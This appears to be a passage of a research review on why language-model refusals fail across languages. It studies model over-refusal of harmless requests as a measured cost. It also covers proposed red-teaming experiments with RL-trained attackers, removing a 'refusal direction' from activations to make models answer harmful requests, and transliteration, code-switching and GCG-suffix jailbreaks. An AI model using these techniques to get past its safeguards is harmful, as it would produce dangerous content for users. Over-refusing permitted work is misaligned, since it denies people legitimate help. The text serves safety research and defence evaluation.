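An experiment could compare five conditions on requests absent from every attacker's training data, with Swahili as the new language and a single target model.

| Condition | Attack on the Swahili request | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | How often the target refuses without an attack |
| Translated replay | The English-trained attacker's English attacks, translated into Swahili | Whether the wording survives translation |
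| Untrained control | The same starting model writes in Swahili, with the same instructions but no RL | What prompting alone achieves |
| English-trained attacker | Writes in Swahili without further training | Whether the learned skill carries over |
| Swahili-trained attacker | Writes in Swahili after practice in Swahili | What training in the language adds |

The untrained control is essential, because a capable model may attack well in Swahili without any RL, as STING's attacker did in several languages. The researchers would also run the untrained and English-trained attackers in English, to measure the original gain. If *T* is the success rate of the English-trained attacker and *U* that of the untrained one, the share of the gain that carries over is

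$$\text{retention}=\frac{T_{\text{Swahili}}-U_{\text{Swahili}}}{T_{\text{English}}-U_{\text{English}}}$$

For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues used RL to raise one attacker's English success rate from 60% to 91%, a gain of 31 points. If the same training raised its Swahili rate from 50% to 65%, retention would be 15/31, or 48%. An attacker might retain most of its gain even if the translated replays failed, which would suggest that it had learned how to attack and not just a set of English phrases.

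Every attack condition should allow the same number of messages to the target per request. For the replays, that means choosing a fixed list of attacks before seeing any Swahili replies. The English and Swahili attackers should also have equal training budgets, including the number of queries to the target. Padmakumar and colleagues found that RL runs vary and some fail completely, so one training run per language would not be enough. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether a difference between the attackers is larger than the difference between repeated runs.

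Native speakers should grade the final replies without knowing which condition produced them. They should also check the training judge before training begins. Otherwise, a Swahili-trained attacker might do worse than the English-trained one only because the judge scored its attempts inaccurately.

The experiment would need more requests than most existing tests use. To detect a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it if it exists) at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent requests in each group is approximately

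$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 40% and 50%, this is

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.24+0.25)}{0.01}\approx 384$$

Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 388, so about 390 per group is a sensible target. The 315 requests in MultiJail and the 200 in HarmBench's standard subset would be too few. With AgentHarm's 176 prompts, a study could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more, even if all the prompts were independent.

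Testing both attackers on the same requests can considerably reduce the number needed. If the two attackers get different results on 30% of the requests, about 230 requests are enough to detect the same 10-point gap.

Comparing the gain from training in English with the gain in Swahili takes more data, as comparing lifts does. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gains would take nearly 800 requests per group if each of the four rates were measured on separate requests and all were near 50%. Researchers could test only for large losses, such as a 31-point gain that almost disappears in Swahili.

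## Why refusal holds or fails across languages

Attack success rates show how often refusal fails in a language, but not why. To look for the cause, researchers who have a model's weights can record its internal activity as it reads a request, alter that activity, and check whether the reply changes.

### Finding and testing a refusal direction

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, known as its activations. To estimate a refusal direction, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests *H* and a set of harmless ones *N*, then subtract one average from the other:

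$$v=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}a(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}a(x)$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the activations at one layer near the end of request *x*. The result points from the harmless average towards the harmful one. Each request then has a score, which measures how far its activations lie along this direction:

$$s(x)=\frac{a(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Any two sets of text produce different average activations, whether or not the model uses the difference. To test whether it does, researchers remove the direction by setting the score to zero and leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, or add it by raising the score. If removing the direction stops refusals and adding it causes them, the direction affects refusal. Arditi and colleagues got both results in English in 2024, and adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests.

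The estimate is ambiguous because a model usually refuses most of the harmful set in English. The direction could therefore reflect the requests' harmfulness, the model's upcoming refusal, or both. Some researchers call it a refusal direction and others a harmfulness direction, although they calculate it in much the same way.

### One direction in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English requests into 13 other languages and tested models from four families. Removing the refusal direction estimated in English made every model answer far more harmful requests in the other languages. On three of the models, removing a direction estimated in German, Chinese or Thai brought the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more in nearly every language.

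These are interventions, so they are good evidence that the models refuse in much the same way in all these languages. But they don't show that a harmful request in Korean reliably triggers refusal. The direction is only the line between two averages, so it can be the same in two languages even if harmful and harmless requests form separate groups in one and overlap in the other.

Wang and colleagues argue that this overlap is a key reason for jailbreaks in other languages. They measured it with the silhouette score. If *a* is a request's average distance from the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance from the other group, its score is

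$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table gives this average, followed by the share of harmful requests the model answered before any intervention.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50, 1.9% | 0.39, 9.6% | 0.31, 0.4% |
| German | 0.22, 3.5% | 0.24, 13.5% | 0.29, 1.4% |
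| Thai | 0.24, 10.0% | 0.21, 21.0% | 0.28, 4.5% |
| Chinese | 0.23, 11.9% | 0.20, 14.9% | 0.28, 3.1% |
| Yoruba | 0.32, 82.9% | 0.29, 74.0% | 0.23, 56.6% |

English has the best separation and the fewest failures on every model, as the explanation predicts. But on Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-best separation and by far the most failures, which contradicts the explanation. German has the worst separation on Llama but nearly as few failures as English.

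In another test, they took the average difference in this space between harmful requests that got through and those the model refused. Adding this difference to refused requests got 20% to 70% of them through, and subtracting it from successful ones made the model refuse nearly all of them. A request's position therefore affects refusal, but the test doesn't show why Yoruba requests end up in the wrong place.

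### Languages in which the model seldom refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that test. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered in each language after Ivanova removed a refusal direction estimated in one of them.

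| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The model already answered most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so Ivanova calculated the share of refusals that each removal eliminated. Removing the English direction eliminated 81% of refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. The English direction therefore transfers well even to languages where the model rarely refuses.

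She concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language. Her figures support this for the Bashkir direction in English, but removing the Tajik direction almost tripled the compliance rate in Belarusian and eliminated 63% of refusals. A noisy estimate could also explain some of the weak results, since the model answers 92% of harmful Tajik requests, leaving few refusals from which to estimate a direction.

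Adding the English direction cut the share of harmful requests answered to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, though the two were more similar at later layers. Comparing directions at a single layer could therefore miss a signal present at other layers. These results come from one model and from machine translations, which she checked using her knowledge of related languages.

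### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model may answer a harmful request because nothing inside it distinguishes the request from a harmless one. It may also register the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. Suppose the detective publisher's chatbot refuses any question that scores above 4 on its refusal direction, and the average scores are as follows:

| Language | Questions about endings | Other questions | Both after adding 4 |
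|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 1 | Not needed |
| Swahili | 3 | −3 | 7 and 1 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 1 | 5 and 5 |

The chatbot gives away endings in both Swahili and Yoruba. In Swahili, questions about endings still score higher than other questions, but not high enough to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba, they don't score higher than the rest. Adding 4 to every score makes the chatbot refuse questions about endings in both languages, so the return of those refusals doesn't show which failure occurred. In Yoruba, unlike in Swahili, the chatbot now refuses every other question too.

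*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested this distinction on three open models in 23 languages. It estimated one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. This held even in some languages where the models refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests.

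That result is compatible with poor silhouette scores. Suppose the harmful and harmless groups differ by 1.5 standard deviations in one dimension and not at all in 99 others. A harmful request would score higher than a harmless one in that one dimension about 86% of the time, but the silhouette score across all 100 dimensions would be below 0.01.

Harmful requests in low-resource languages, like the Swahili questions in the example, tended to score lower than those in high-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues restored much of the lost refusal by adding the direction, though these languages needed a larger addition. This intervention shows that the models can still refuse in these languages. The evidence that they recognise harm comes only from the scores, which may reflect a difference in the activations that the models themselves never use.

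The harmful and harmless sets also come from different collections of prompts, so some of the separation could reflect topic or style.

The paper's title is stronger than its findings. Aziz and colleagues conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. They also trained a small classifier on the activations and added the direction whenever the classifier flagged a request in one of six low-resource languages. On Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that still got through. On Qwen, it had flagged 68% of those that got through, and the model answered them even with the direction added. These flagged requests were about a quarter of all the harmful requests in the test, so a low score on this one direction can't be Qwen's only problem.

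### Translated, mixed and transliterated requests

Translation is only one way to change the language of a request. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared four, using 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and 18 languages:

- full translation into the other language;
- code-switching, which translates only the harmful phrase and leaves the rest in English;
- transliteration, which translates the request and then spells it in another script, such as Korean in Latin letters;
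- "translationese", which translates the request, translates it back into English and then translates it again.

They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same structure, so differences in topic and style are less of a problem than in the previous study.

Refusal depended heavily on the form of the request. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 15% of requests in ordinary Hindi, 48% in Hindi translationese and 99% in transliterated Hindi. In Yoruba, it failed to refuse 100% of full translations and 82% of code-switched requests. Across languages, the failure rate depended less on resource level for code-switched requests than for full translations.

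Ifebi and colleagues propose that three of these forms work for different reasons. In full translation, the model usually represents the harm, but too weakly to trigger refusal. They suggest that transliteration destroys this representation and that code-switching disrupts the model's identification of the language, but their main internal measurements cover only full translation, so these two explanations are hypotheses. Code-switching may have a simpler explanation. The harmful phrase is the part in the weaker language, so it may fail to trigger refusal for the same reason that a full translation does.

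The transliteration results also need checking. Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 75% of Yoruba requests in standard spelling but refused every transliterated one. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so transliteration should remove little more than accents and other marks. The paper also reports that Qwen's rate of failing to refuse was 48 percentage points lower for transliterated Russian than for English. Its English rate would therefore have to be at least 48%, but Wang and colleagues measured 9.6% for the same model on a similar set.

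The scoring makes the proposed causes harder to test, because any fluent reply that isn't a refusal counts as a success. If transliteration prevents the model from understanding a request, many of its answers should be useless, but these scores wouldn't distinguish them from useful ones.

Ifebi and colleagues trained classifiers (probes) to detect harm from the models' activations on fully translated prompts. The probes worked well in high- and medium-resource languages, including some where refusal often failed, which agrees with Aziz and colleagues' results. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell almost to chance in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues found better separation in Yoruba on two of the same models, but at an earlier layer and without matched pairs. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so it is unclear whether these models recognise harm in Yoruba.

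The two studies also disagree about whether a strong harm signal is enough to produce refusal. Ifebi and colleagues found no case in which the harm signal was strong but the refusal signal was suppressed, and infer that refusal works whenever it receives enough input. But when Aziz and colleagues artificially strengthened the harm signal in Qwen2.5 7B, the model often still failed to refuse.

*Minionese* also found that the directions its probes used to detect harm in other languages differed from the English one by 40 to 65 degrees for high-resource languages and nearly 90 degrees for the lowest-resource ones. This seems to contradict the shared direction, but with 770 requests per language and thousands of dimensions, many different probes would fit equally well. Comparing two probes trained on separate halves of the English data would show how much of the angle is noise.

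Ifebi and colleagues looked for several refusal directions at once. Only the first separated harmful from harmless requests well on average in other languages, and it barely separated them in the lowest-resource group of languages. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational because they didn't alter the activations to test any of these explanations.

### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

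Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) also point to shared representations in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, arguing that a jailbreak tends to work on two models when they represent ordinary text in similar ways. They studied 20 open models and 33 attacks. Attacks that gave the model a persona transferred far more often than those that used a cipher because, they argue, cipher attacks rely on quirks of individual models.

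An earlier version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), explains how they measured similarity. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 other prompts each model placed closest to each one. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two resulting sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G_1\cap G_2|}{|G_1\cup G_2|}$$

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other fairly well. This varied among less similar pairs, some of which still shared many weaknesses.

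To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues intervened by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then became more likely to work on the model it imitated. That model had not changed, so the imitator had become a better guide to its existing weaknesses. However, the training also changed other things about the imitator, such as how it writes.

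A second project concerns the meaningless suffixes that GCG produces. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 of them for each of four models and tried them on requests for which they hadn't been optimised. For each pair, they measured how far the suffix lowered the request's score on the refusal direction:

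$$\text{push}=s(\text{request})-s(\text{request with suffix})$$

On every model, suffixes with a larger push were more likely to work on new requests. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. The push also predicted which suffixes would transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but successes in the other direction were too rare to analyse.

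Most of this evidence is statistical. When Ball and colleagues changed the search to favour a larger push on Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell at the highest settings. This supports a causal role for the push, but the effect on transfer was small in absolute terms.

Ben-Tov and colleagues have stronger causal evidence about where a suffix acts. Before a chat model replies, it processes a few fixed formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message. When the researchers blocked information from passing from the suffix to these tokens, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. Copying the internal signals at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed ones work. For most suffixes, blocking this route defeated over 60% of jailbreaks even when the researchers had already written the reply's agreeable opening.

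None of these projects compared the same attack in two languages. Two models can represent English similarly but Swahili differently, and one model may represent the same request differently in the two languages. Researchers could adapt the similarity measure by giving one model the same harmless prompts in both languages and comparing each prompt's neighbours. They would then have to test whether wrappers transfer better between languages that share more neighbours.

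The formatting tokens stay the same when the request is in Korean, which is a reason to expect some transfer. But a suffix tuned on English requests might not control those tokens in a Korean prompt.

### Predictions for transfer between languages

A simple model combines these findings. Suppose a model refuses a request when its score *s* is above a threshold *τ*, and a wrapper lowers the score by *w*. The lift in language *l* is then the share of requests that the model would normally refuse but that the wrapper pushes to the threshold or below:

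$$D(l)=\Pr(\tau<s_l\le\tau+w_l)$$

If all languages fully share the same refusal mechanism, *τ* and *w* are the same in every language. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful requests average 2 above the threshold in English but 0.5 above it in Swahili.

| Type of prompt | English success | Swahili success | English lift | Swahili lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
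| Plain request | 2% | 31% | – | – |
| Weaker wrapper (*w* = 2) | 50% | 93% | 48 points | 62 points |
| Stronger wrapper (*w* = 4) | 98% | nearly 100% | 95 points | 69 points |

The weaker wrapper has a larger lift in Swahili and the stronger one has a larger lift in English, even though each works the same way in both languages. A difference in lift between languages is therefore not enough to show that a wrapper works differently in them. However, the shared model predicts that any wrapper will succeed at least as often in Swahili as in English, because Swahili requests start closer to the threshold.

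Some of Atil and colleagues' results contradict this prediction. On the smaller Qwen model, their optimised wrapper succeeded much less often in Telugu than in English, even though the model refused plain requests less often in Telugu. The wrapper must have had less effect on refusal in Telugu, or the model must have failed to give a relevant answer. Limited ability in Telugu could cause either.

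Safety training against a wrapper only in English would produce the opposite exception, with *w* small or even negative in English and larger in other languages. Such training may explain Claude Sonnet 4's results in English and Turkish.

Tokenisation could also reduce *w* for a suffix optimised on English requests. The closest evidence comes from transliteration, which keeps the words but changes the tokens. However, that evidence is from plain requests, and the effect could come either from the changed tokens or from the model having seen little text with the unusual spelling.

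The shared direction has stronger support than the idea that a wrapper works by lowering the score. Researchers have tested the direction by intervention in many languages, while the evidence about wrappers is mostly correlations for English suffixes. None of these studies measured *w* for the same wrapper in two languages.

An experiment could test whether a wrapper works the same way in English and Swahili by scoring requests with and without it in each language, then adding back whatever it had subtracted. If this restored refusal in English but not in Swahili, the wrapper would be working differently in the two languages, even if its success rates were similar.

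## Defences tested in several languages

A developer can try to stop a jailbreak at several points between the prompt and the final reply, but each kind of defence relies on something that may not work in a new language.

| Defence | How it works | What must carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Changes the model's weights so that it refuses more harmful requests | The learned tendency to refuse |
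| Self-checking | Adds an instruction to review the answer before giving it | The model's ability to follow the instruction and judge its own text |
| Internal steering | Changes the activations as the model reads a request | The direction, and the score at which to apply it |
| Input guard | Screens the prompt before the model sees it | The guard's ability to recognise harmful requests or wrappers |
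| Output guard | Screens the reply before the user sees it | The guard's ability to recognise harmful answers |

An output guard has an advantage against unfamiliar wrappers because it checks the reply. If the detective publisher's chatbot names the murderer, it gives away the ending, whatever the reader claimed in the prompt. But the guard has to work in the language of the reply, which may differ from that of the prompt.

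### Asking the model to check its answer

Atil and colleagues tested two defences on the same models, languages and attacks. For the first, they told the model to write a full answer, label it safe or unsafe using a short list of guidelines, and revise it if it was unsafe. The table gives the average unsafe rates on HarmBench across the ten languages, with and without this instruction.

| Target model | Plain requests | Logic attack | Optimised wrapper |
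|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% → 0.2% | 58% → 13% | 28% → 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% → 0.7% | 11% → 3% | 24% → 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% → 14% | 53% → 33% | 68% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% → 22% | 56% → 39% | 87% → 77% |

Self-checking worked best on GPT-4o and Sonnet. Sonnet's unsafe rate under the optimised wrapper fell to 0.5% or less in every language, including three where it had been above 40%. GPT-4o's rate fell to 3.5% or less in nine languages but was still 25% in Bengali, where the wrapper had been most effective.

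On the smaller Qwen model, the instruction raised the unsafe rate for plain requests in English from 11.5% to 27.5%. The rate also rose in Spanish, German and Chinese, but fell in the other six languages. Atil and colleagues suggest that Qwen follows instructions too poorly to benefit. That could explain why the defence didn't help, but not why it made replies less safe in the languages Qwen handles best. The first step, writing a full answer, may have led the model to draft answers it would otherwise have refused, and it may then have failed to remove the harmful parts. In languages it handles less well, it may have written more invalid replies, which don't count as unsafe.

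Atil and colleagues also list Llama 70B among the models that benefit from self-checking. It did benefit on plain requests and the logic attack, but self-checking didn't lower its average unsafe rate under the optimised wrapper, where its rate in English rose from 47.5% to 84.5%.

They report these results as percentage improvements:

$$\text{improvement}=100\times\frac{\text{rate before}-\text{rate after}}{\text{rate before}}$$

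This measure exaggerates changes when the starting rate is close to zero. The worst result in their tables is −1,500%, for Qwen on plain English requests from AdvBench, where unsafe replies rose from 3 to 48 out of 520, or about 9 percentage points. The result for Llama 70B under the optimised wrapper in English was only −78%, but its rate of unsafe replies rose by 37 percentage points.

The formula is undefined when the starting rate is zero. Yet the AdvBench results list an improvement of 3.7 for Sonnet under the logic attack in German, where it gave no unsafe replies before the defence. That figure matches 19 unsafe replies out of 520, so it is probably the unsafe rate after the defence, in which case the table lists a deterioration as an improvement. Several other entries with a starting rate of zero follow the same pattern.

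Atil and colleagues did not try self-checking on harmless requests, so its cost to ordinary users is unknown.

### A classifier for replies

Their second defence was a small output guard. They converted each reply into an embedding and trained a classifier to separate safe replies from the rest, counting invalid replies as unsafe. They trained it only on Qwen2.5 7B's replies to plain HarmBench requests, so the training data included no replies to jailbreaks.

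Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe replies that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

| Replies tested | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain requests | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Other five models, plain requests | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
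| All six models, logic attack | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| All six models, optimised wrapper | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Atil and colleagues conclude that the classifier generalises well to jailbreaks but not to other models' replies to plain requests. Part of the difference arises because unsafe replies were more common in the jailbreak test. About 64% of all replies to the optimised wrapper were unsafe, even without counting invalid ones, so a guard that blocked every reply would have scored an F1 of at least 0.78. Only about 15% of the other five models' replies to plain requests were unsafe. If few of those replies were invalid, blocking them all would give an F1 of about 0.26, so the classifier's score of 0.68 may be better than it looks.

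The scores are also somewhat optimistic, because each row shows the best of 18 versions of the classifier, chosen by its result on that test. No single version is the best in all four rows. Under the optimised wrapper, the classifiers did better in Telugu, Bengali and Swahili than in other languages, but the best and worst languages varied between versions.

### Detecting jailbreaks before the model sees them

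Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, built an input guard called MLJailDe. It reads only the prompt, so a developer can put it in front of any model. They used a language model to translate 270 English jailbreaks and 270 harmless English prompts into ten languages, including Bengali, Burmese and Swahili.

For each prompt and language, the program made three translations and translated each one back into English. A model scored how well each back-translation matched the original, and the program discarded poor matches. To pass the second check, a translated jailbreak had to get a harmful reply from a model, and a translated harmless prompt had to get much the same answer as the original. The program kept the best translation that passed both checks, if there was one.

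The final set had 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts in 11 languages, including English. Of the 2,700 possible combinations of a jailbreak and a new language, only 969 (36%) produced a usable translation, compared with 73% for harmless prompts. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the requirement that a translated jailbreak still work. The 36% can't be read as a rate of cross-lingual transfer, because it also depends on translation accuracy and because they don't say how many of the English originals would have passed the same check.

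The guard turns each prompt into a list of numbers *z*. Part of its training minimises, for each prompt *i*,

$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}$$

Here *P*(*i*) is the set of other prompts in the training batch with the same label, the sum over *j* covers every other prompt in the batch, and *τ* is a constant. The loss falls when *z* is closer to prompts with the same label than to those with the other label. Training also teaches the guard to predict the label.

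The formula groups all jailbreaks together, so a Bengali role-play and a Swahili request for something different should end up close to each other. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as grouping jailbreaks by intent across languages. They also tried grouping each prompt only with its own translations, which is closer to their description, but the guard then wrongly flagged more harmless prompts.

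They tested the guard on another 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts, each in all 11 languages. The F1 score they highlight, 98.5%, comes from the best of five training runs, which averaged 97.3%. When they trained the guard only on English, it caught about 35 of the 330 test jailbreaks (10.6%). Thirty of the 330 were in English, so it may have caught hardly any in the other languages.

Most of the improvement came from having translated examples. F1 was 96.7% with ordinary translations and no quality checks. The checks added less than two points, about the same as the difference between the best and worst of the five runs.

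To test the guard on unseen languages, Jiang and colleagues left one language at a time out of training. F1 on the omitted language averaged 97.1%. The lowest was 87.7% in Burmese, where the guard caught 25 of 30 jailbreaks. F1 stayed above 95% when they left out six languages at once. This is good evidence that the guard can handle a new language after training on several others.

There is no comparable evidence for new kinds of attack. Jiang and colleagues drew the test jailbreaks from the same collection as the training ones, did not hold out any type of attack, and did not let an attacker revise prompts in response to the guard. A guard could therefore miss an unfamiliar jailbreak in English even if it recognises familiar ones in Burmese.

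### Steering the model back towards refusal

Aziz and colleagues use a classifier they trained on the models' activations to correct weak refusal in low-resource languages. Their program adds the refusal direction if the classifier labels a request harmful and removes that direction if it labels the request harmless.

One version learned only from ten high-resource languages, while the other also used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the language it would protect. The table shows average refusal rates in six low-resource languages.

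| Target model | Requests | No steering | High-resource data only | With 64 added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful | 28.8% | 55.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless | 13.5% | 16.4% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful | 70.3% | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmless | 10.1% | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful | 32.5% | 24.3% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless | 5.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% |

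With the added examples, the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests across the three models grew from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. The best competing steering method reached 33.6 points with the same data. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed, and replies took at most about 2% longer.

Without the added examples, steering made Llama refuse fewer harmful requests. This can happen because the method removes the refusal direction whenever the classifier mislabels a harmful request, even if Llama would have refused that request on its own. Adding the direction when needed but never removing it would avoid this problem, but would also give up a way of reducing false refusals.

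The effect on harmless requests was very uneven. On Qwen, refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.6% to 25.6% in Sinhala and from 7.0% to 15.6% in Khmer, but on Gemma they fell from 30.4% to 25.6% in Yoruba. The judge also tended to overcount refusals. In a check of 600 replies, its labels differed from people's on 45, and in 32 of those it had counted a reply as a refusal when the model had given some of what the user wanted.

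Aziz and colleagues say the method does not guarantee robustness to adversarial prompts. A wrapper could be especially damaging if it made the classifier label a harmful request harmless, because the program would then remove the refusal direction and help the attacker. Developers also need access to the model's activations to use the method.

### Training and guard models for many languages

Shen and colleagues tried multilingual safety training on Llama 2, but it did little for low-resource languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which uses templates to produce safety examples in many languages, reports better results with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of MultiJail requests that succeeded when sent as plain requests.

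| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | 1.6% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the new examples | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on preferences | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| MPO, an earlier multilingual method | 1.6% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| RefusEU, another earlier method | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

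Fine-tuning on the new examples reduced successes in the low-resource languages by almost two thirds. The paper reports that the training, which covered 43 languages, transferred to 16 others. Llama 3.1 may have learned enough of these languages in pre-training for safety training to build on, which would fit Shen and colleagues' explanation for their poor results. However, success rates were low before fine-tuning, and a model that refused everything would score 0% on this test. RefusEU's nearly perfect results therefore need to be considered together with its replies to harmless requests.

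MPO did slightly worse than Meta's own model here. Lemofouet and colleagues describe MPO as consistently better than standard preference training on multilingual safety tests, so its benefit may depend on the test or the judge.

Some safety training has made models easier to jailbreak. Lemofouet and colleagues review a project in which researchers trained open models to imitate refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, and jailbreak success rates rose by up to 16.6 points. The researchers blamed ambiguous refusals in the training data, and filtering these out made the increase smaller. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe evidence that teaching a model a new language can weaken its refusals even when the training text is harmless. A developer who adds a language should therefore repeat the safety tests in the languages the model already supported.

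Refusal training can also make a model less useful. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse reduced the correctness and fluency of its answers more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. For low-resource languages, training on a balanced mix of languages preserved correctness more reliably than training only on English, while fluency was about the same with both methods.

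Guard models trained on local data have done well in several projects that Lemofouet and colleagues review. SEALGuard used 266,000 prompts in nine languages, some translated and some collected locally, and blocked 48% more unsafe prompts than Llama Guard in tests focused on Southeast Asia. MrGuard, which was trained with reinforcement learning and explains its verdicts, remained robust when attackers mixed languages. Simply translating the training data made a third guard, LionGuard 2, perform worse. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite, but their test prompts were also translations, while LionGuard 2 had to handle the mixed English that people write in Singapore.

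A developer can instead translate every prompt into English and check the translation with an English guard. In one comparison, this worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. But Dan and colleagues warn that translation can introduce toxic content or hide it, especially in dialects and text that mixes languages.

A guard model's English score is a poor guide to how well it will work in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guard models it tested scored highest in English, where one Qwen model reached an F1 of 98.56. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) measures missed harm and false alarms separately in 17 languages, which is more informative than a single score. The 17 languages include Hindi and Thai but not Swahili, Bengali or Yoruba.

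### Harmless requests refused by mistake

Refusing too many harmless requests is also a problem, and models already do this in some low-resource languages without any added defence. In Aziz and colleagues' tests, the unmodified models refused about 1% of harmless requests in high-resource languages and 10% in low-resource ones. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The judge tended to overstate refusals, which may have inflated these rates.

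False refusal rates don't always follow a language's resource level. Akinode and colleagues tested models on harmless prompts containing alarming words, and the models often refused nearly half of them. Prompts in African languages mainly increased the share of off-target replies. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked older models to rewrite hateful text without the hate. The models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish than in Chinese, although both are high-resource languages. Text length didn't explain the difference.

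When jailbreaks are rare, even a guard with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless prompts than jailbreaks. In a test where half the prompts were jailbreaks, MLJailDe caught about 97% of the jailbreaks and flagged about 2% of the harmless prompts, on average. If only 100 of every 100,000 prompts to a chatbot were jailbreaks, the same rates would mean catching about 97 jailbreaks and blocking about 2,000 harmless prompts, so roughly 95% of the blocked prompts would be harmless. If the false-alarm rate were twice as high in Burmese, the guard would block about 4% of Burmese speakers' harmless prompts.

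### Adaptive attacks and adversarial training in English

The tests of self-checking, the output classifier, MLJailDe and steering all used fixed prompts. Nasr and colleagues found that such tests are a poor guide to how a defence copes with an adaptive attacker, who can also switch languages. If MLJailDe misses 3.4% of jailbreaks and its errors are independent, ten different attempts have a 29% chance of getting at least one past it, though that prompt would still have to work on the model. An attacker who learned that the guard was weaker in Burmese would need fewer attempts.

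One defence is to train models against adaptive attackers, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Neither that work nor the smaller experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues shows whether such training in English also protects a model against attacks in other languages. OpenAI did not break down its main results by language, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defender models on English benchmarks.

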